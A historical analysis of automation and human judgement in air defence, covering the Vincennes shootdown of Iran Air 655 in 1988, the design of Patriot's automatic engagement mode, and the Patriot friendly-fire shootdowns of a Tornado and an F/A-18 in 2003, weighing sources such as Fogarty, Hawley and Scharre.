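| 10:24:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. When one of the ship's guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell in the operations room. An officer there stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers held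 fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because no radar signals from it suggested an attack, but he knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off.

### What the system recorded and what people reported

Navy analysts reconstructed the flight from the ship's tapes, and the results differ sharply from what the crew told Rogers and later remembered.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
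|---|---|---|
| IFF | One civil code, 6760, throughout | A military code, 1100, used by Iranian F-14s |
| Height | A steady climb to 12,950 ft at launch | A descent, with several people remembering about 7,800 ft |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3.35 miles from the centreline | Off the line that airliners followed, and turning toward Montgomery |

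The Navy had an interest in clearing Aegis, and the head of its Aegis programme office at the Dahlgren laboratory led the technical experts. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that officers had feared for weeks that the system would be blamed. But the crew of USS Sides independently saw the aircraft climbing and read a similar civil code, and intelligence sources confirmed the code. The recordings are much better evidence than the memories of the Vincennes crew.

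The identification supervisor, the petty officer who reported the military code, was querying aircraft from a separate panel. The panel displayed replies from an area whose distance and direction he set by hand, and the area did not move with the aircraft. He left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Humid air was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Fogarty thought this was the likely source of the code, though nobody could confirm it. The code never appeared in the main Aegis data for the airliner.

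Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while Sides gave it 4131. The ships' computers matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later the British ship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then called up 4474 could have read that aircraft's height and speed instead of the airliner's. One operator called it up for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the identification supervisor remembered for the airliner.

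Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over the data link because no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131, but that reasoning does not cover 4474. The tapes did not preserve what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer called up on their consoles, so confusion over 4474 remains possible. There is no direct evidence that it affected the decision.

Vincennes sent Iran Air 655 five warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civil one, and Sides sent a fourth on the civil one. The Navy's briefing for arriving ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, so the crew could infer almost nothing from silence there. The pilot could have heard the warnings on the civil frequency, but Fogarty thought he was probably not listening, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of air traffic controllers.

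The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, had jurisdiction over the case, according to a US diplomat in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). Its inquiry found that the attempts to contact the airliner had used the wrong frequency and addressed an "Iranian F-14" that did not exist, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. This description fits the military warnings well, three of which called the airliner an Iranian fighter or an "Iranian F-14", but the civil warnings addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed.

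Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have known they were for him. Fogarty judged the Navy's standard wording ambiguous for this reason. Only the last warning, from Sides, included a transponder code, which was close to the airliner's. Less than a month earlier, British Airways Flight 147 had answered a challenge from USS Halyburton, turned as the ship directed, and nearly collided with another airliner. Vincennes could not easily have asked air traffic control about the flight either, because American warships in the Gulf had a single radio for civil frequencies, and retuning it could take more than an hour.

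When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, another petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the busy internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown a climb. Three others supported him, though Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently. Some of them may also have been remembering readings from after the shot. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles, which matches the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit.

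### Who fired

Captain Rogers authorised the missiles, and Aegis did not fire by itself. The crew had to complete several steps before it would launch. For more than a minute, the officer at the air-defence console pressed buttons in the wrong order, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. Meanwhile, the missile supervisor requested a guidance radar 23 times without success, because nobody had completed the authorisation. After Rogers turned the key, the officer selected the Standard missile and confirmed the order aloud, and the supervisor pressed "firing authorize" at 10:24:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

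The hostile identification also came from the crew rather than the system. An operator applied the first label under the standing order, and the crew added "F-14". Vincennes had an automatic identification rule that could label tracks "assumed enemy", but only if they were above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise aircraft types.

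Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the system, he "might not have engaged". Others later used this to argue that more automation would have prevented the loss. But the data showed only where the aircraft was going, how fast, and which civil code it was sending. This made it much more likely that the aircraft was an airliner but didn't prove it, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and air corridors too.

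### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

Sides was about 18 miles away and under Rogers's tactical control. Its crew tracked the airliner, locked a fire-control radar on to it and heard Vincennes call it an F-14. Two crew members read the aircraft's code and height and concluded that it was an Iranian passenger flight. They said they told their tactical action officer, who did not recall being told. An observer described growing excitement in the ship's operations room and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

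The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west.

This is good evidence that a crew could read the data correctly in the time available, but weaker evidence that Rogers should have reached the same conclusion, because Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was heading for Vincennes. Still, the other three reasons applied equally to Vincennes. Its officers knew that Iran had no record of bombing with F-14s, although intelligence had warned them that Iran might modify the aircraft to do so. The captain of Sides also did not have to recognise an airliner to decide against firing, since he could believe that it was an F-14 and still think it harmless.

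### Why the crew got it wrong

The mismatch between the tapes and the testimony puzzled Fogarty, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. They called this "scenario fulfilment", which means fitting new information to a story one already believes. Once the tactical information coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he expected it to descend and reported that it was descending.

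Considerable evidence supports this. The intelligence warnings, the gunfight and the memory of Stark had led the crew to expect an attack, and an early report wrongly identified the aircraft as an F-14. They then took each further detail as confirmation, including the aircraft's radio silence and its slight distance from the centre of the air corridor. Rogers's adviser accepted the reports of descent without looking at the readout in front of him, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them".

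However, the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and its explanation is hard to test. A simpler mistake could have produced the same reports. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator had called out only distances, which listeners took for heights, or that he had swapped the two numbers on his screen. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, noted that the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would get exactly that rate, because each mile the aircraft came closer would look like a loss of 1,000 feet. Expectation would still help explain why nobody caught the error.

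The displays made the crew's mistake harder to catch. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched showed position, course and speed, but not current height. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to look down at a small readout and compare successive numbers. The airway appeared as a single line, slightly out of place, instead of a band 20 miles wide. Crowe, who visited a mock-up of the operations room, recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

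Crist had already pointed out that a quick look at the adviser's readout would have shown the climb, and the crew of Sides did read the height correctly. Both points are fair, but a display should also work for someone who has only seconds to look while a colleague shouts the opposite. Poor design helps explain why the report of a descent went uncorrected for the critical 20 to 30 seconds, though not who first made it.

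Rogers had also rearranged his team, putting his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him as adviser and giving the ship's own air-defence post to a less experienced officer. The adviser also had to handle radio reports to the regional commander, which left him less time to check the air picture. Crist thought the change reasonable but found that it had removed a second check on the petty officers' reports. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a thesis whose abstract The Black Vault reproduces, likewise considers the organisation and its circumstances as well as stress.

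Military Wiki's *Iran Air Flight 655* notes that other critics blame the captain's aggressiveness. The gunfight was arguably avoidable, since no merchant ship had asked for help that morning and Montgomery had been ordered south before Vincennes went north. During the fight Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, although its crew, in warnings to the airliner, identified it as a ship in international waters.

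In Rogers's defence, the boats had fired on his helicopter, his superiors approved the attack, and the rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters while they remained a threat. He testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward him. He also let the aircraft come eight miles closer than the point at which Vincennes had said it would fire, which doesn't suggest he was eager to shoot it down. The decision to pursue the boats helps explain why the crew were under such strain so close to an airport and beneath a civil airway, but it cannot explain why they reported that the aircraft was descending.

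The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" approaching in silence, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but if he was right, the procedures were more dangerous than any single mistake, because an airliner that behaved normally and did not hear the radio had almost no way to prove it was harmless. Crist said he would correct the order that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

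### Blame and settlement

On the day of the shootdown, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been outside its normal air corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares this account with Fogarty's findings, which contradict all three points. Crowe had evidently repeated the ship's report. The ship's message that evening described the aircraft as flying at 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour) and descending at 7,800 feet.

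Fogarty found no negligence by Navy personnel, and Crowe argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. (Iran faced similar criticism in 2020, when it left its airspace open and shot down a Ukrainian airliner.) No American officer or sailor was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and the Defense Secretary ordered the withdrawal of the one administrative censure Crist had reported. The Navy planned to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, and a research programme on decisions under stress followed.

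Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million in compensation. It paid *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault. President Reagan had sent Iran a note of deep regret in 1988, but the settlement included no formal apology.

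## Patriot's automatic mode, from its design to 2002

A Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire without a human order for each shot, whereas USS Vincennes could not launch a missile until its captain had turned a key and his crew had pressed several buttons in the right sequence. The US Army began fielding Patriot in January 1984 as a defence against aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the Army had great confidence in it afterwards.

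### The control stations and the launchers

Patriot is deployed in batteries, each with one radar, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station. The crew runs the rest of the battery remotely from this station, a shelter on a truck. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the station is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted soldier sit at its two consoles, and a third person handles communications. One console operator's job is to start and monitor engagements, and the other's is to keep the battery from firing on friendly aircraft.

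A battalion normally has six batteries. Its control station, the information and coordination central, has no radar, so the tactical director and an assistant work with the tracks that the batteries send them. The director and assistant decide which identity to use when two batteries identify the same aircraft differently, and they can order a particular battery to fire. The battalion can also engage targets automatically, but only through batteries that are in automatic mode.

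The launchers have a separate status, standby or ready. A launcher on standby cannot launch missiles, so a battery can be in automatic mode and still be unable to fire. After the first Patriot shootdown of 2003, commanders used standby to get a second look at each target. But automatic mode stays on while the launchers are on standby. Hawley explains that if the system has already selected a target when the crew brings the launchers to ready, the first available launcher fires. Someone who orders the launchers to ready only as a precaution can therefore launch a missile unintentionally, as happened in April 2003.

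### How the software chooses a target

Patriot also has automatic and manual identification modes, which crews set separately from the engagement mode. In automatic identification, the software scores each track. An aircraft gains points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to an agreed safe corridor, and loses them for hostile behaviour, such as entering prohibited airspace or jamming the radar. The software labels the aircraft friendly if its score is high, hostile if it is low, and unknown if it is in between. A valid encrypted IFF reply overrides the score. Crews cannot change the point values, but they can choose between three sets, for peacetime, rising tension and war. An operator can also change a label by hand.

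Whether the system may fire on a label depends on the weapons control status, which commanders can set for the whole area or for particular blocks of airspace. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual gives these rules for automatic fire:

| Status | Friend | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | no | no | no |
| Weapons tight | no | no | yes |
| Weapons free | no | yes | yes |

The software then ranks the eligible targets, mainly by the importance of what they threaten. It also calculates how long the crew can wait before firing at each one, by subtracting the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to reach the place it threatens. If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 35 seconds to reach the aircraft, the crew can wait 55 seconds. The software checks the list every second.

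In automatic mode, the system works through this list itself. The crew can set an "operator override time" of up to 30 seconds, which is the minimum time a target stays on the list before the system fires. During that time, an operator can put a hold on the target or relabel it as a friend. The system makes a final IFF check before launch.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits step five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic mode fits step six, where the operator has a limited time to object. With an override time of zero, it is closer to step seven, where the computer acts first and then informs the operator. Depending on the override time, two batteries in automatic mode could give their crews very different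 chances to prevent a mistake.

### The inheritance from Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. This is one engineer's account, which Hawley passed on decades later, but it would explain why Patriot's two modes were so different. The semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the older Hawk missile system, while the automatic mode was far more automated.

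Safeguard had to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once a person had authorised the start, the computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable, because airliners and friendly fighters do not fly at that height, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Failing to fire could mean losing a city, so by the threshold described earlier, it made sense to fire even on weak evidence.

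Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart. If its software misclassifies one harmless object in 1,000 as a missile, and ten harmless objects cross the defended area each day, it will report a false missile about once every 100 days. At the same error rate, 2,000 friendly flights a day will produce two false missile reports a day, each for an aircraft with people aboard. If the enemy fires six real missiles on one of those days, a quarter of the reported missiles will be false, and on a day when the enemy fires none, all of them will be.

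Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A person might handle them better, but only with enough time and experience.

### How much could the crew control?

Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was mostly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement as it developed. The 1987 manual suggests that he overstates this a little. A crew could forbid automatic fire in a block of airspace where friendly aircraft were refuelling, or restrict it to hostile tracks. The crew could also lengthen the override time, hold fire on one target, or go back to semi-automatic mode.

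However, crews made most of these choices about places and labels before an attack. The choices protected a friendly aircraft that was where the planners expected it to be, but did much less to help an operator with a few seconds to judge whether a track's label was right. An Aegis crew could write its own conditions for speed, height and range, while a Patriot crew had to accept the point values that came with the software. Hawley's criticism is fair for the last seconds before a launch, when an operator could do little except allow the launch or stop it.

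By 2003 batteries also had an automatic mode for ballistic missiles only. This mode would avoid firing on aircraft only if the software never classified one as a ballistic missile.

### The Army's changing guidance

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service. Some people in the Army already wanted automatic to be the normal mode, but the early studies found it unsuitable against aircraft and other conventional threats. The first units to receive Patriot had guidance not to use the automatic mode. It stayed in the system because Safeguard's logic was available and because a mass attack in the Cold War might have required it.

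This caution did not last long, at least on paper. The U.S. Army's February 1987 manual called automatic the "preferred engagement mode" because of the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts". The Army had aircraft in mind, since Patriot first gained a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles through upgrades that began in 1988. It had therefore endorsed automatic fire well before any crew fired at a Scud. But the manual left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, and it does not show which mode crews actually used.

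The PAC-1 and PAC-2 upgrades changed what the system had to recognise. In the Army's 1987 list of the radar's functions, identification came directly after detection. A later U.S. Army manual, *Patriot Air Defense System*, lists "target classification" between the two. The PAC-2 missile, which reached units during the build-up to the Gulf War and the war itself, carried a stronger explosive and larger fragments that could destroy a ballistic missile's warhead. Its fuze had one setting for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles, and the software selected which one to use.

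### Automatic fire in 1991

Iraq fired Scuds, a family of ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT, puts the flight time of the Al Hussein, an Iraqi version of the Scud, at six to seven minutes. The slides allow the officer in the control station 10 to 60 seconds to check a target. A battery's own radar follows only the last part of the flight, so the officer has less than the full flight time to approve a shot.

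For example, if the radar gets a firm track at 80 km on a missile travelling at 2 km per second, the missile will hit in 40 seconds. If the interception has to happen 15 km out, and the interceptor averages 1 km per second, the crew has about 17 seconds to decide. That is enough time for a quick check but not a slow one, and two missiles arriving together would halve the time for each. The longest override time, 30 seconds, would be too long to allow this interception.

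Patriot crews engaged the Scuds in what Hawley and colleagues call a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". People had switched the mode on but did not approve each shot.

No Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions several reports of close calls, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode, but he calls them anecdotal and gives no dates or units. Bertuccelli also lists "ghosting", the appearance of false targets on the operators' displays, as a problem during the war. These reports lack the detail to show how often the system nearly fired on friendly aircraft, but they were a reason to investigate.

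The clean record from a short war against a few dozen missiles could not have shown that the automatic mode was safe enough to leave on while many friendly aircraft were flying. If one automatic engagement in 20 hit a friendly aircraft, the chance of 40 engagements without such a mistake would still be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent.

### How many Scuds did Patriot destroy?

Patriot seemed a triumph during the Gulf War, but scientists were questioning its record by April 1991. A year later Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, told a House committee that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. Bertuccelli quotes him as putting the interception rate at "possibly even 0%". In 1992 the Army claimed success in more than 70 per cent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 per cent in Israel. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that only about 9 per cent of engagements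 had the strongest kind of evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead.

Patriot's success against the Scuds is hard to measure, partly because it is unclear what counts as success. The U.S. Army, describing the later PAC-3 missile, explains that an interceptor that explodes near its target may only break it up or push it off course. The explosion can look like a hit from the ground even though the warhead carries on and lands somewhere. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 of Patriot's success against the Scuds, but in 2017 Hawley declined to take a side. The Army's original claims were clearly too confident, but how often Patriot succeeded is still uncertain, because weak evidence of a hit does not prove that the interceptor missed.

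The dispute matters here because the Army's trust in the automatic mode grew out of this apparent success. If Patriot destroyed few warheads, automatic fire brought little benefit for its risks. But neither side's figures measure how well the system chose its targets. It could correctly identify a Scud and then miss it, or hit every Scud and still be likely to mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

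### Less training, more trust

After the war the U.S. Army worried less about Soviet air raids and more about missiles like the Scud. Its *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) calls such missiles "perhaps the most alarming air threat" in the regions where American forces might fight. It also notes that missile attacks on cities could weaken public support for a war unless the defence was credible, which gave the Army a reason to value Patriot's reputation as well as its performance.

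At the same time, according to Hawley, the Army cut training for Patriot operators and crews and let their experience decline. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that inexperienced people often held key posts in the battery and battalion control stations. Training relied on routine drills, which gave crews little practice in working out unfamiliar situations. The culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

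The first two habits make sense against a ballistic missile, since a crew may have only seconds. Together with the third, they gave a crew little chance to discover that a track was wrong. Semi-automatic mode would not have solved this by itself, because an operator who trusts every recommendation will also approve the wrong ones.

### The warning of 1992 and the tests that followed

In 1992 Hawley was working on a different automation project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss, Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He warned the people who developed the system and its training, but could not persuade them. He also explained his reasons in a paper, which remained unpublished until the Army released a later version in 2005.

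That version, by Hawley and colleagues, starts with how designers divide work between people and machines. If they automate everything they can, operators are left with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate, which may not form a job that anyone can do well. A Patriot operator in automatic mode no longer has to choose targets, but must still notice when the system has chosen a bad one. That takes a good understanding of both the air picture and the software, and the operator gets less practice at it than someone who makes every decision. The report also warns that a long run of successes can lead people to stop checking. Automation often requires more training, it adds, but the Army was providing less.

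The 2005 text cites later research and mentions the 2003 shootdowns, so it cannot show exactly what Hawley wrote in 1992. It also describes a general kind of failure and does not predict particular faults in the radar or software.

According to Hawley, a series of Army operational tests before 2003, in which soldiers used Patriot under realistic conditions, showed that its automatic logic sometimes misclassified tracks. He gives no test dates or error rates, so it is impossible to say how common the problem was. The developers looked for technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence, but their software upgrades did not fully fix it. Crews' training and procedures did not reflect the findings either. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but never tested whether they could.

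Hawley is the main source for this account. He had doubted the automatic mode since before 1984, so he may have been inclined to see later events as proof that he was right. But he also blames his own profession. The Army's human-performance specialists had concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires, and when tests showed operators struggling, the usual response was to call it a training problem to fix later. Most of those problems stayed unfixed. The specialists' reports on Patriot did not mention the Vincennes, although researchers in their field had discussed it widely. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile.

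## The Patriot shootdowns of March and April 2003

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied jets that their screens showed as missiles. The first shootdown killed both men aboard a British Tornado, and the second killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

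According to Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot batteries destroyed all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles they fired at in the same weeks, and did not fire at six others because of where those missiles were going to land.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile shot down Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 as it flew back to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, Dave Williams. The jet was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent when the missile hit it at 17,938 feet, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Sources give the date as either 22 or 23 March because it was 11:48 pm on 22 March by Greenwich time and 2:48 am on 23 March in Kuwait.

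The jet's IFF transponder had a fault. Ground staff had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out that he had turned the transponder off. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Some power failures did not show up in the cockpit, and a press report in the AI Incident Database describes a warning light that failed along with the transponder. Because the crew did not know about the fault, they had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF.

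Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, still says the crew may have switched the transponder off over Iraq and forgotten to turn it back on. The board had the wreckage and the flight recorder, so its view deserves more weight.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, so Scharre goes too far in inferring that the battery could not have detected the Tornado's signal even if the transponder had worked. The missing codes mattered only if the transponder fault had silenced Mode 4 and left Mode 1 working, not if the whole transponder had lost power.

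The Patriot software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The criteria were very broad because they covered many different anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a jet descending toward a runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that many coalition aircraft could have met the existing criteria.

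Because its transponder had failed, the Tornado did not send the reply that would have identified it as friendly, and the missing reply also counted as evidence that it was a missile. The other Tornado of the pair landed safely, presumably because its transponder replied.

### What "autonomous" meant

The board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here meant that the battery was working alone, cut off from the network, and did not refer to automatic firing. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. Scharre adds that the crew were using older equipment than they had trained on, and that it could not exchange data with the newer model their battalion used.

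On either account, the crew saw only what their own radar detected. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that they depended on one source of identification, the Mode 4 query, which failed.

The board attributed the wrong classification to the broad criteria. The missing links deprived the crew of their best chance to question it. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. FlightGlobal's account can mislead on this point, because it attributes the wrong classification to the battery being restricted to "autonomous mode".

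### The decision to fire

A lieutenant and two enlisted soldiers were in the control station. According to Scharre, others were guarding the battery's perimeter because an American sergeant had thrown a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base at 1:30 that morning, and nobody knew whether more attacks would follow. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles and, according to FlightGlobal, monitoring up to 50 tracks. Then a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them.

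The lieutenant asked other Patriot units over the radio whether they could see the track. None could, but their radars may not have been in a position to. The IFF query got no answer, nobody had reported coalition aircraft in the area, and the crew fired.

Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, FlightGlobal less than a minute, and Scharre only "seconds". The lieutenant's radio call suggests more than a few seconds, since she had to ask and wait for answers. The sources may be counting from different moments, such as the first detection or the appearance of the missile symbol.

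The crew faced a deadline only because the system had labelled the jet a missile. The jet was not attacking the battery, and at 250 metres per second it would have needed 100 seconds to cover the roughly 25 km between them. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. But people who believe that a missile is homing on their own radar have a strong reason not to wait. The board considered the crew fully trained, though their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

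The best evidence indicates that a person approved this shot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, an earlier work by Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the battery as operating in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve each engagement. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode, but it describes a crew who had to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes the crew as acting on the computer's recommendation.

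Some evidence suggests that the battery was in automatic mode. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's habit of using that mode. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, which would have had little point if every battery was already doing so. But this is evidence about Patriot units in general, and it is weak evidence about this battery. The software probably erred first by mislabelling the aircraft, and the crew then accepted the label and fired.

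### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

A Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile. It destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. FlightGlobal and Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) date the incident to 25 March, while other accounts place it one day after the Tornado shootdown.

The pilot himself decided to attack. The Air Force called the attack accidental and said he had not known that the radar belonged to a Patriot battery, according to the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Another pilot complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis" and said they now had one fewer radar to do it with. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, pilots had been dropping chaff, turning hard and calling the airborne controllers to get the battery to stop.

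None of these accounts shows that the battery was about to fire, since a radar can lock on to an aircraft without its crew having decided to shoot. Still, the pilot was in a similar position to the crew who had fired on the Tornado. He had a signal that looked threatening, and a missile might be on its way before he could identify the source.

Ding and Scharre count the incident near Najaf as a third Patriot friendly-fire incident, which gives three in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. Hawley counts only the two shootdowns, which gives two in 11, or 18 per cent. His figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong thing, because the battery near Najaf did not fire.

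### The new orders and the gap in them

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. They also had batteries keep launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before anything launched. Batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

| Label on the track | Mode | What people had to do before a launch |
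|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | Semi-automatic | Bring the launchers to ready, then approve the shot |
| Tactical ballistic missile | Automatic | Bring the launchers to ready |

The orders guarded well against another shootdown like that of the Tornado. But once a track was labelled a ballistic missile, the only human step now left before launch was changing the launcher's status.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, gives good reason to doubt Scharre's claim that nothing at the time suggested the system might confuse aircraft with ballistic missiles. Riggs had been embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, and he watched false ballistic missiles appear on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the news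 crew that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

One of the battalion's officers wrote daily reports on the problem for higher command, and its commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement, and nobody warned the pilots. According to an Army briefing mistakenly posted on a public website, a battery in Jordan had also had false missile tracks before the war, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

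### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. American troops were advancing on Baghdad through the same area, and intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads. The Patriot batteries covering the advance stood in a line along the highway instead of in their usual wide pattern.

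US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence. One battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's control station, where the operators also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, detected it too and concluded that both the battery and the unit it was defending were targets. The reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

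Riggs's sources identify the second battery as Echo. They said its screens showed a highly credible ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. It looked unlike any of the false tracks the crew had seen before.

The battalion's tactical director then gave an order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired two PAC-3 interceptors at the target as soon as it came off standby. According to Scharre, White saw them, called them out over the radio and tried to evade them, but both hit his jet and killed him.

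In Central Command's version, as The Washington Post reports it, the control station ordered the launch of two missiles, which makes the shot sound deliberate. Riggs, like Hawley and Scharre, instead describes an order to bring up the launchers, which he says "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. He published this ten months before Central Command's summary and 13 years before Hawley's account, so it is unlikely to be an excuse invented later. Both versions may describe the same spoken order, since ordering the launchers to ready had the same effect as ordering them to fire.

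If Hawley is right about what the director meant, this was an automatic engagement that a person set off without intending to. By CNAS's own account, this battery was in automatic mode, so people were on the loop, although CNAS at one point describes humans as "in the loop" for both shootdowns.

### Why standby did not produce a second look

Standby stopped the system from firing until a person acted, but it did not require that person to check anything first. Commanders needed "ready" to mean that someone had looked at the target and wanted to fire. The tactical director took it to mean getting prepared, a natural response when a missile seems to be coming. An alarm convincing enough to need careful checking was therefore also likely to make someone take the system out of standby.

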